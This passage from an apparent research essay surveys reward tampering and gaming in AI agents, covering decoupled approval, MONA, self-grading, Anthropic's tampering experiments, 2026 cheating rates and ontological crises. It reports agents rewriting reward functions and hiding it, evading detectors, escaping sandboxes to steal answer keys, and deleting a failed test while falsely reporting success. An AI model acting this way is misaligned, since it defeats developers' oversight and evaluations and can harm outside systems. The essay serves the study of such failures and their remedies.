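4. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to the rating the agent receives, and ignores all later ratings.

Suppose the policy works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor rates work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average, to 6 for work and 5 for tampering. This preserves the true difference of 1.

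The general proof uses the policy-gradient update. If k is the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true rating and c the corruption, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Splitting off E[c] is valid only if the corruption is independent of the action the agent asks about.

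That assumption often fails with people. A reply that persuades a user that flattery is a virtue raises the ratings of flattering replies in particular. In the example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, tampering gets an average rating of 10p, which exceeds work's rating of 1 when p is above 10 percent. A policy that starts below this level would still learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee like this holds when tampering is rare, but they do not prove it.

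They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built to study tampering (*REALab*, 2020). Ordinary simulators deliver rewards through a channel the agent cannot alter, but REALab stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and then unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

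| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
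| True rewards through a channel the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rating each action for its long-term value and ignoring later ratings. An agent trained this way had no reason to seek out the blocks, but it still used them when it came across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, decoupling reduced tampering to 6 percent, the same level as for the agent that could not gain anything by tampering.

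The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Decoupled approval takes little computation, but it is demanding for the supervisor, who has to judge an action that never happened. In a conversation, the model would send one reply and the supervisor would rate a different one. The REALab experiments avoided this difficulty by taking approval from a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards. They also used about 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could rate.

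### MONA: approval before the outcome

Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) keeps the rating attached to the action taken and limits the rating's influence by training each step only on that step's own reward (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). This reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing what actually happens.

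The published diagram of MONA has no path from an action to the rewards of later steps. A MONA agent therefore provably has no incentive to control later states or rewards, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge rewarded the tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both get a reward of 0.9, and the code then gets 1.0 for passing all the easy tests or 0.6 for passing 60 percent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with both rewards, which total 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favors easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.9 in either case. In the experiment, ordinary training produced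 trivially easy tests. MONA had lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another test, on loan applications, the model wrote a summary without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from that summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone without mentioning it, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

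In the third test, an agent in a small grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. Using the released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the agent cheated this way in 91.5 percent of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA.

The protection depends on giving approval before the outcome is known. Farquhar and colleagues also based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions of a frozen model that read them. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model restored the path from summary to decision to score.

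Like approval-directed agents, MONA agents miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent could have found move 37, which surprised experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs or flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

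The quality of the approval matters too. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera world with models that had learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best of these runs had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of episodes, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer. Shorter training may explain much of the difference, since that run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million.

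If MONA were applied to conversations, an overseer would score each reply before the user responds, which would remove the causal path from the reply to the reward through the user's later ratings. But the learners in Krueger and colleagues' game also trained only on immediate reward, and selection still led them to give up immediate reward for later reward. If developers train several models with MONA and release the one that users rate highest after a month, they still reward influence over those users.

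## Graders within reach of the model: self-grading and tool-using agents

When a language model works as an agent on a computer, developers often care more about the state in which it leaves the computer than about the text it writes. A programming task may end with a test suite that runs on the files in a folder. A customer-service task may end with a query that checks whether the right order in a database is now marked as cancelled. Scoring is therefore partly based on states again, as in the older picture of an AI with goals about the world. A program can compute such a score because the score depends only on the state of one computer, which the program can read.

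The agent can also write to that computer. The final state consists of the work, w, and everything the grader relies on, g, such as the test files, the program that runs them and the logs it reads. Developers want R(w; g₀), the score of the work under the tests they wrote. If the tests run in the agent's own folder, they get R(w; g), the score under the tests as the agent left them. The standard agent in the rocks and diamonds example was in the same position. The agent's commands can again affect the score through the grading code, as the classical tampering argument requires.

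Suppose a run gets a single score at the end, an honest attempt passes with probability p, and developers notice tampering with probability q and give it 0. Tampering has the higher expected score whenever 1 − q > p. An agent that can do the task nine times out of ten gains from tampering only if it goes unnoticed more than 90 percent of the time. If it can do the task one time in ten, tampering raises its expected score even when developers notice 85 percent of cases. The incentive is therefore strongest on the tasks an agent finds hardest.

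An agent can also pass a test dishonestly without changing the test. Suppose it must repair a faulty function, and its repairs work 60 percent of the time. Its average score depends on where the tests run and whether it can read them.

| What the agent does | Tests in the agent's folder | Clean copy of the same tests, run elsewhere | Hidden tests, run elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
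| Writes code that only returns the answers the visible tests expect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the tests so that they always pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that returns the expected answers without solving the problem is gaming the reward, because the tests run as written but check too little, while an agent that edits the tests is tampering with the reward function. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems where agents can easily do either, and it checks for edits to the test files separately from other cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models on longer tasks with tools, where the shortcuts include skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata and tampering with functions used in the evaluation. NIST, the US government's standards agency, asks evaluators for scoring functions that resist "gaming or subversion".

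### Models that set their own grades

A model has the most direct access to its grader when it grades itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model graded itself given the same prompt, but the reward came from comparing its answer with the correct one. In a third, it did not grade itself. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

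Africa and Ting prove that a model's best policy is to give itself the top grade if doing so always yields the maximum reward of 1, honest work yields at most some smaller amount r, and the option never goes away. With discount factor γ, a model that gives itself top grades forever earns 1/(1 − γ). A model that works honestly for one step and then gives itself top grades earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r whatever the discount factor. The proof is this simple because inflating a grade takes no time and cannot fail. Much of the wireheading argument depends on whether an intervention earns more reward than the task, and under these conditions it always does.

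The models behaved as predicted. On summaries, Llama's grades rose to nearly 1 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside the model. The average gap between grade and accuracy was 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. When the grade did not affect the reward, the gap was 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks. Control over the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the gap on summaries. Some of the remaining 0.55 may be a difference of scale, because the study measures accuracy by overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score.

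When the model's own grade is the reward, the reward does not depend on the summary, so training no longer corrects poor summaries. Llama's summaries could therefore be poor without Llama having chosen to neglect them. Mistral still got 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, probably because it kept an ability it already had. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but accuracy was not rewarded in this condition.

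Grade inflation is closer to altering the grader than to gaming it, because the model sets its own grade directly instead of fooling a flawed judge. But the designers gave the model that control and put no barrier in its way. The result shows how quickly a model learns in training to inflate its score when nothing stops it. It doesn't show whether a model would look for a way to do so that developers meant to close.

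### From flattery to the reward function

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues studied that question by training a model on a series of tasks in which cheating earned more reward. In the first task, the model could cheat by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave the model a task it had not been trained on, with access to a version of its own code that it could edit to raise its reward.

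The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 percent, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to do this in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, 100,000 trials would have produced about 137 cases, so chance cannot explain the difference.

Flattery games a grader that rewards agreement, the altered checklist corrupts the information a grader reads, and the last step changes the reward function itself. Training had rewarded the milder forms but never the last one. The strongest reason to study gaming and tampering together, even though they need different defences, is that a habit learned on a badly written test can carry over to a well-written one that the model can edit. Training the model to be harmless did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training away the flattery reduced that rate substantially,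 but not to zero.

The set-up made tampering more likely because the researchers chose tasks that rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a private space to plan in. Anthropic drew no conclusion about how often the models of the time would tamper in realistic settings.

Later work came closer to ordinary training. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own production environments that it knew could be exploited. The trained model was willing to tamper with its reward function. In simulated security exercises, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, which the original model never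 did.

Flaws in real training tasks were enough to produce dishonesty in the August experiment, without any material written to teach it. But the developers had selected the flawed tasks, and they regard the run as a plausible picture of training without serious efforts to prevent cheating. The misbehaviour was also narrow. When a test had no clear grader and no harmful way to raise the score, the model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. It targeted whatever kept it from a high score, which in most of these tasks meant stealing the right answer and leaving the grader unchanged.

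### Training in the gridworlds

In small artificial worlds, researchers can watch gaming develop from the start. Çağatan and Zhao's text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds include a boat race in which the boat earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one tile instead of completing laps, but as in the tomato world, the prompt did not state the task. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its score for actual progress rose from −9 to 22. A version of the same model that reasons before acting scored 48 without that instruction.

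In another world, a short route leads through a hazard and a supervisor is sometimes absent. All four models scored much better on observed reward than on the intended measure, but they took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so their scores are poor evidence that they were exploiting the supervisor's absence.

Reinforcement learning widened the gap between observed and intended reward in smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. They argue that a model that immediately finds a routine with a decent reward stops exploring before it discovers the safe one. Prompts that encouraged exploration, finer assignment of credit to individual moves, and a bonus for varied behaviour did not solve the problem. The failure in the boat race is gaming because the reward function and its inputs remain intact.

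### Rates in tests and in ordinary use

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and assessed whether each measured what it was meant to, covered all of it, and would generalise to real deployment. They rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. Two studies supported the concern, including one in which gaming generalised to reward tampering. But the base rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions. They also note that many of the risk signals in this literature come from artificial settings.

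This criticism is fair to the Denison experiment, which used a purpose-built curriculum and found tampering in only 0.14 percent of attempts. But the low rate is less reassuring about training than about use. The researchers never trained the model on the task where it could edit its reward, so 0.14 percent is how often it tampered before any training on that task. Suppose such training began, with tampering scored 1 and honest work 0, and the RLHF drift penalty was the only restraint. With the penalty's weight β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of tampering by exp(10) and tamper in about 97 percent of attempts. At β = 0.5, it would tamper in only 1 percent.

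The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, and it is now easier to judge whether such behaviour occurs naturally. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a large file that another team was still using. That agent left the scorer intact, so a high rate on this benchmark does not show that a model alters graders.

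The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests with a clearly defined scope, without prompting any model to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each run. Because the monitor misses some cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports the cheating rates for five models. The models searched the internet for existing solutions, attacked systems outside the scope and probed the evaluation software for leaked answers. When researchers asked them about it afterwards, they did not always admit it.

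METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at much longer tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-written summary of METR's findings, lists searches for hidden test cases and exploits that modify themselves. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) analysed 8,600 real programming sessions for severe cases of agents evading monitoring or misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the tests had been converted.

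| Source | Setting | Rate | What the rate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, with the range from Faisal | 20 models, ordinary tasks for agents | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of runs | Gaming, altering the scorer and crossing other boundaries |
| 茄子, on the tests by UK AISI | Five models, cybersecurity tests | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs | Forbidden routes to the answer, including attacks on the test system |
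| URIBurner, on METR's report | Tasks of eight hours or more | At least 16% of successful runs | Gaming and exploits |
| Zhang | Real programming sessions | About 2% of sessions for each behaviour | False reports and evasion of monitoring, including disabled tests |

These percentages are not directly comparable because METR's is a share of successful runs. If agents succeed on a quarter of very long tasks, 16 percent of successes is only 4 percent of all attempts. Gray Swan's estimates are also imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Even so, a gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be noise, and it suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

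Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. The complaints are unverified and don't show how many sessions went well, but they fit the pattern that altering a test is a small part of what agents do wrong.

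Some of what researchers count as cheating may be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model had access to a chess engine and was told it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess". Astra used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. After Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts and lost. Thaman's benchmark offers similar evidence, since models gave an explicit rationale in 72 percent of cheating episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving (quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026).

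Five attempts is a small sample, and a definition also works as a warning. Better wording cannot solve the whole problem, because MIRI also describes agents that ignored an instruction not to cheat while mentioning it in their reasoning, and UK AISI counted actions that its rules expressly prohibited or that were out of scope.

The 2026 evidence answers half of Uuk and colleagues' objection. Gaming and overstepping occur in ordinary tests and use, at rates well above those in the 2024 experiment, and agents also disable or delete tests in real work. The classical case, in which an agent rewrites the function that computes its training reward, is still mostly confined to staged experiments. There is also little evidence of successful concealment. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent's actions could have fooled a user even on closer inspection, but none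 in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs.

### Isolation, penalties and removable parameters

The most direct remedy is to run the original tests on the finished work, on a machine the agent cannot reach. This computes R(w; g₀), which is current-reward-function optimisation applied to a single run. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent plans with the original function. Here the developers' set-up applies it, so the method does not depend on how the agent plans.

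Isolating the grader does not prevent gaming, as the table of test arrangements shows, and it protects the grader only while the barrier holds. Faisal describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Everitt and colleagues had expected capable agents to get around such barriers. An agent that already tends to attack graders may also attack an isolated one, even if developers never reward it for doing so.

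Developers can instead detect cheating and penalise it. Suppose a flagged run scores −c. If the detector catches a fraction q of cheating, a cheating run averages 1 − q(1 + c), which is worse than honest work when

q > (1 − p)/(1 + c).

For a task the agent can do one time in ten, the detector has to catch 90 percent of cheating to keep it from outscoring honest work on average if a flagged run scores 0, and 45 percent if it scores −1. A larger penalty also lowers the scores of honest runs flagged by mistake. If the detector flags 5 percent of honest runs and a flagged run scores −c, an honest attempt averages 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05c. This falls below zero once c exceeds 1.9, and an agent that gets 0 for submitting nothing would then do better to give up.

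The calculation also treats q as fixed, although training favours whatever the detector misses. In the REALab experiments, an agent trained against a detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Researchers disagree about how good current detectors are. Gabor and colleagues found an AI judge highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little to it. Efroni (2026) considers human inspection and AI judges potentially unreliable, so *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program to record when an agent takes one. The counts are reliable but cover only the planted shortcuts. A model's written reasoning often does not reveal that it has exploited a loophole, so *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looks for cheating in the gradients, the directions in which an answer would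 push the model's parameters.

When agents work together, catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents still copied the same cheat when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned it down. A rejection is milder than a penalty in training, but the results show that any agent that reads a record of caught cheating can learn the method from it.

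Developers can also repair the tasks. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. A more capable model finds flaws that its developers overlooked, so environments that previous models did not exploit may still need repair.

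A newer approach allows for some cheating in training but tries to keep it out of the finished model. GRAFT, a method from October 2026, is designed so that runs flagged for cheating change only a removable set of parameters, while other runs change the rest. Developers then delete the removable parameters before release. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) had used a related technique in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* to isolate dangerous knowledge in modules that can be switched on or off.

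In principle, this method avoids a weakness of penalties. Penalizing detected cheating gives undetected cheating a higher reward by comparison, which trains the model to fool the detector. If a flagged run keeps its reward but updates only the removable parameters, hiding the cheating earns no extra reward. But the method relies on the detector just as heavily. Cheating that the detector misses changes the permanent parameters, and what the model learns from honest work flagged by mistake is lost when developers delete the removable parameters.

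The classical designs aimed to give an agent no reason to tamper, even when it could. Isolating the grader removes the reason to alter it within a training run, as long as the barrier holds. Penalties leave tampering possible but reduce the agent's reward for it. With removable parameters, tampering stays possible and rewarded during training, but removing the parameters also removes part of what the model learned from it. None of these remedies fixes a test that checks too little, which is a more common problem for current agents than tampering with the grader.

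## Ontological crises: goals stated in an outdated picture of the world

A goal about the physical world may refer to things that a better theory leaves out, whereas a test suite refers to files and functions that still exist when the agent finishes its work. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose programmers assign a utility to each state of its world model, or *ontology*. If the agent replaces that model, the old utility function doesn't assign values to the new model's states, and the agent cannot plan until it has a new utility function.

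In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Suppose its programmers wrote code that averages the kinetic energy of the atoms listed in the agent's model and returns 1 if the average corresponds to 20°C. The agent then adopts a quantum model, whose states contain no list of atoms. The code may crash, or it may return 0 for every state, which would make all plans equally good. This can happen without anyone tampering with the function, and even if the new model predicts the region better than the old one did.

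### Goals stated in observations

Changing an agent's model of the world does not change its inputs. A thermometer that read 20 before the change still reads 20 afterwards, so a utility function defined on its readings needs no translation. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids the crisis this way, by maximising the values in its reward channel, and that people and other animals partly rely on something similar.

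De Blanc nevertheless finds this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it changes in the world. A reward signal is "only a proxy for these external changes", and the agent may try to manipulate it. Hibbard designed model-based utilities to remove the incentive for such self-deception, but a utility defined on a model can lose its meaning when the agent replaces that model.

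Soares argues in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) that better sensors do not remove the problem, because designers can rarely rule out an easier way to get the right readings than achieving the goal. He cites an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002, in which an evolutionary search was supposed to design an oscillating circuit. The search instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

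### Translating the utility function

De Blanc's alternative is to keep the goal about the world and translate it. Both models have a finite number of hidden states, and they share the same possible actions and sensor readings. A map φ gives the probability φ(s′|s) that a new state s corresponds to an old state s′. The utility of the new state is then the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(s′|s) U₀(s′), summed over the old states s′.

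A new state that corresponds equally to an old state worth 1 and one worth 0 is therefore worth 0.5.

The map should depend on how the models work and not on what anyone has called their states. If the models are identical except for the names, it should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. De Blanc therefore looks for maps that let each model simulate the other. This needs a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. For each action, the simulation has three steps:

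1. Translate the new state into old states with φ.
2. Apply the action in the old model.
3. Translate the result back with ψ.

The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts for the same action. De Blanc also requires the new model to simulate the old one, and translated states to produce similar sensor readings. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used in the RLHF drift penalty.

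### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into either end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc ran the search ten times from random starting points, and it found several local optima. The table shows the best map. The last two columns are calculated from de Blanc's results. The second-to-last column is for an agent whose original goal was the third place.

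| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 3 | Probability the simulation gives to the true result of a step right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.50 | 36% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, which is also the intuitive answer. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it expected.

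The simulation is much less accurate in the middle. Starting from new place 3, the agent is about equally likely to be at old place 2 or 3. A step right takes it to old place 3, with probability 0.503, or to old place 4. Old place 3 translates back to new place 4, the correct result, with probability 0.715, so the simulation is right only 36 percent of the time (0.503 × 0.715). No map could fit perfectly, because crossing the old corridor takes three steps and crossing the new one takes four. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information, but new place 3 returns to itself only 28 percent of the time.

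The example is also easy because the agent can see the right end. A goal of seeing the right-end signal would have given the same answer without any map. The map matters for goals like reaching old place 3, which looks the same as old place 2. For that goal, the map sends the agent to new place 4 and gives new place 3 half credit. This is reasonable, although the original goal doesn't settle whether the programmers would have wanted half credit. The search also ignores the utility function, so in a large model it could get the one distinction the goal depends on wrong if the rest of the fit was good.

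De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. A model with only 100 on-off variables has about 10³⁰ states, and φ needs a probability for each pair of old and new states. De Blanc also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if their states are continuous.

### The diamond maximiser

De Blanc's programmers at least understand the old model and can inspect the new one. *Ontology identification* requires designers to search a world model they did not write for the things their goal refers to. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) list this among the open technical problems in building reliable agents and ask which kinds of world model would make such identification possible.

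The standard example is a machine that makes as much diamond as it can. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) measures diamond by the total time carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The example leaves out the complexity of human values and allows the designers unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky argues that the problem is still extremely hard, so complex values cannot be the only source of difficulty. In a comment on the proposal, Paul Christiano doubts that this problem is much easier than the one people really care about.

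*Ontology identification problem*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, distinguishes two things an agent's designers may not know. The first is what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be something beneath quarks. Even if they know that, they may not know how the agent's model represents diamonds, for example when its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, as AIXI's are.

The designers could try to fix the representation in advance. Arbital describes a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms, so that a simple program can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside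 the simulation, and it is unclear what the agent would do in ours.

Letting the agent consider quantum hypotheses does not help if its utility function doesn't count anything in them as carbon. Suppose the agent is 99.9999 percent sure that the world is quantum, and its utility function returns 0 for every quantum state. A factory that produces a million tonnes of real diamond adds nothing to its expected utility. A plan that would produce one gram if the world were made of classical atoms adds a millionth of a gram, so the agent prefers that plan.

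A sensible agent would instead conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* but gives no formula for it. The problem would probably arise well before an AI discovered new physics, because a practical agent would reason about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without changing its physics.

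Rebinding can also require a decision about values. An agent that thinks of atoms as indivisible has no view on whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could write that. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who are used to whole human minds have to decide how much they care about a mind with some of the same parts.

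*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods. In the corridor example, the corridor gained a place, but everything the agent cared about still existed. An agent with the goal of collecting phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning objects released, would find nothing in modern chemistry to collect. Even a perfect translation method could not tell it what to do instead.

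### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some concepts are certain to have a counterpart in a new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove this for hidden quantities that meet two conditions, which they illustrate with the temperature of a gas. Take two well-separated chunks of gas in equilibrium:

- **Mediation:** once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the other.
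- **Redundancy:** either chunk alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Suppose another model makes the same predictions about the two chunks, and its hidden quantities fully explain the connection between them. Those quantities must then account for all the information the chunks share. This includes the temperature, which either chunk reveals, so the other model's quantities must determine it. Without further assumptions, only concepts that can be recovered from each chunk alone are certain to translate, because the other model might use the full state of one chunk as its hidden quantity.

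The result also holds approximately. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches usually have the same majority result, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

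De Blanc's agent could therefore, in principle, keep its temperature goal. If its quantum model meets the theorem's conditions, temperature is a function of the quantities in that model, even though the model has no list of atoms. The theorem shows that this function exists, but the agent would still have to find it.

The guarantee also requires the old and new models to agree about the relevant observations, but agents often change models because the old one made a wrong prediction. For example, the two corridor models make different predictions about what the agent will see after three steps from the left end. Many observations also have no suitable concept underlying them. Two single flips of the coin are related through its bias, but neither flip is enough to determine the bias. Even when a concept translates, designers cannot use the theorem to check whether it is the one they meant.

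### Specifications in words and pictures

Designers can avoid writing the goal in the terms of any particular model by specifying it with text descriptions and images, as Hibbard proposed for model-based utilities. One of his examples is a utility of "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", where a name, an address, a physical description and photographs identify John Smith. If the agent's model changes, the agent can look for a match again, so the specification may become attached to a different structure. Hibbard thinks people do something similar when they learn about the world and attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers.

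This requires some knowledge of the environment in advance. Designers can write a utility function for chess directly because they know the whole environment, but they would have nothing to describe in a completely unknown world. Hibbard places the physical world between these cases. He assumes an algorithm for matching descriptions to structures but does not provide one.

The match may also be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein warn that an agent trained on many examples of happy people might conclude that people value human-shaped things that imitate happiness, and build simple animatronic figures. They suggest agents should detect such ambiguities and ask their operators about them. Arbital points out that the agent must then be able to find its operators in the new model. If its goal system describes the operators as made of carbon atoms, but its new model contains only quantum fields, it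 has the original problem again.

A commenter on the Arbital entry argues that the whole difficulty comes from writing goals directly into a model, and that whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. This is a good objection to the diamond examples, which all begin with a hand-written definition. But the approaches the commenter has in mind define behaviour in terms of perceptions, so de Blanc's worry about proxies applies again. An agent that learns "diamond" as the cause of certain pictures might take the word to mean the gem or the screen that displays the pictures. What the agent learns therefore depends heavily on the matching step that Hibbard left open. Language models now do something close to this matching when they grade text against written criteria.

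## Whether rewards stated in natural language remove the ontological crisis

A developer can train a language model on the rule "respect the user's consent" without defining consent in terms of atoms, database entries or anything else in a world model. An AI judge scores the model's answers against the rule. De Blanc's agent lost its goal because its programmers had written the goal in terms of a world model that the agent later replaced. Stating the goal in ordinary words may avoid this problem, or the same problem may arise in the judge, which has to work out what the words refer to.

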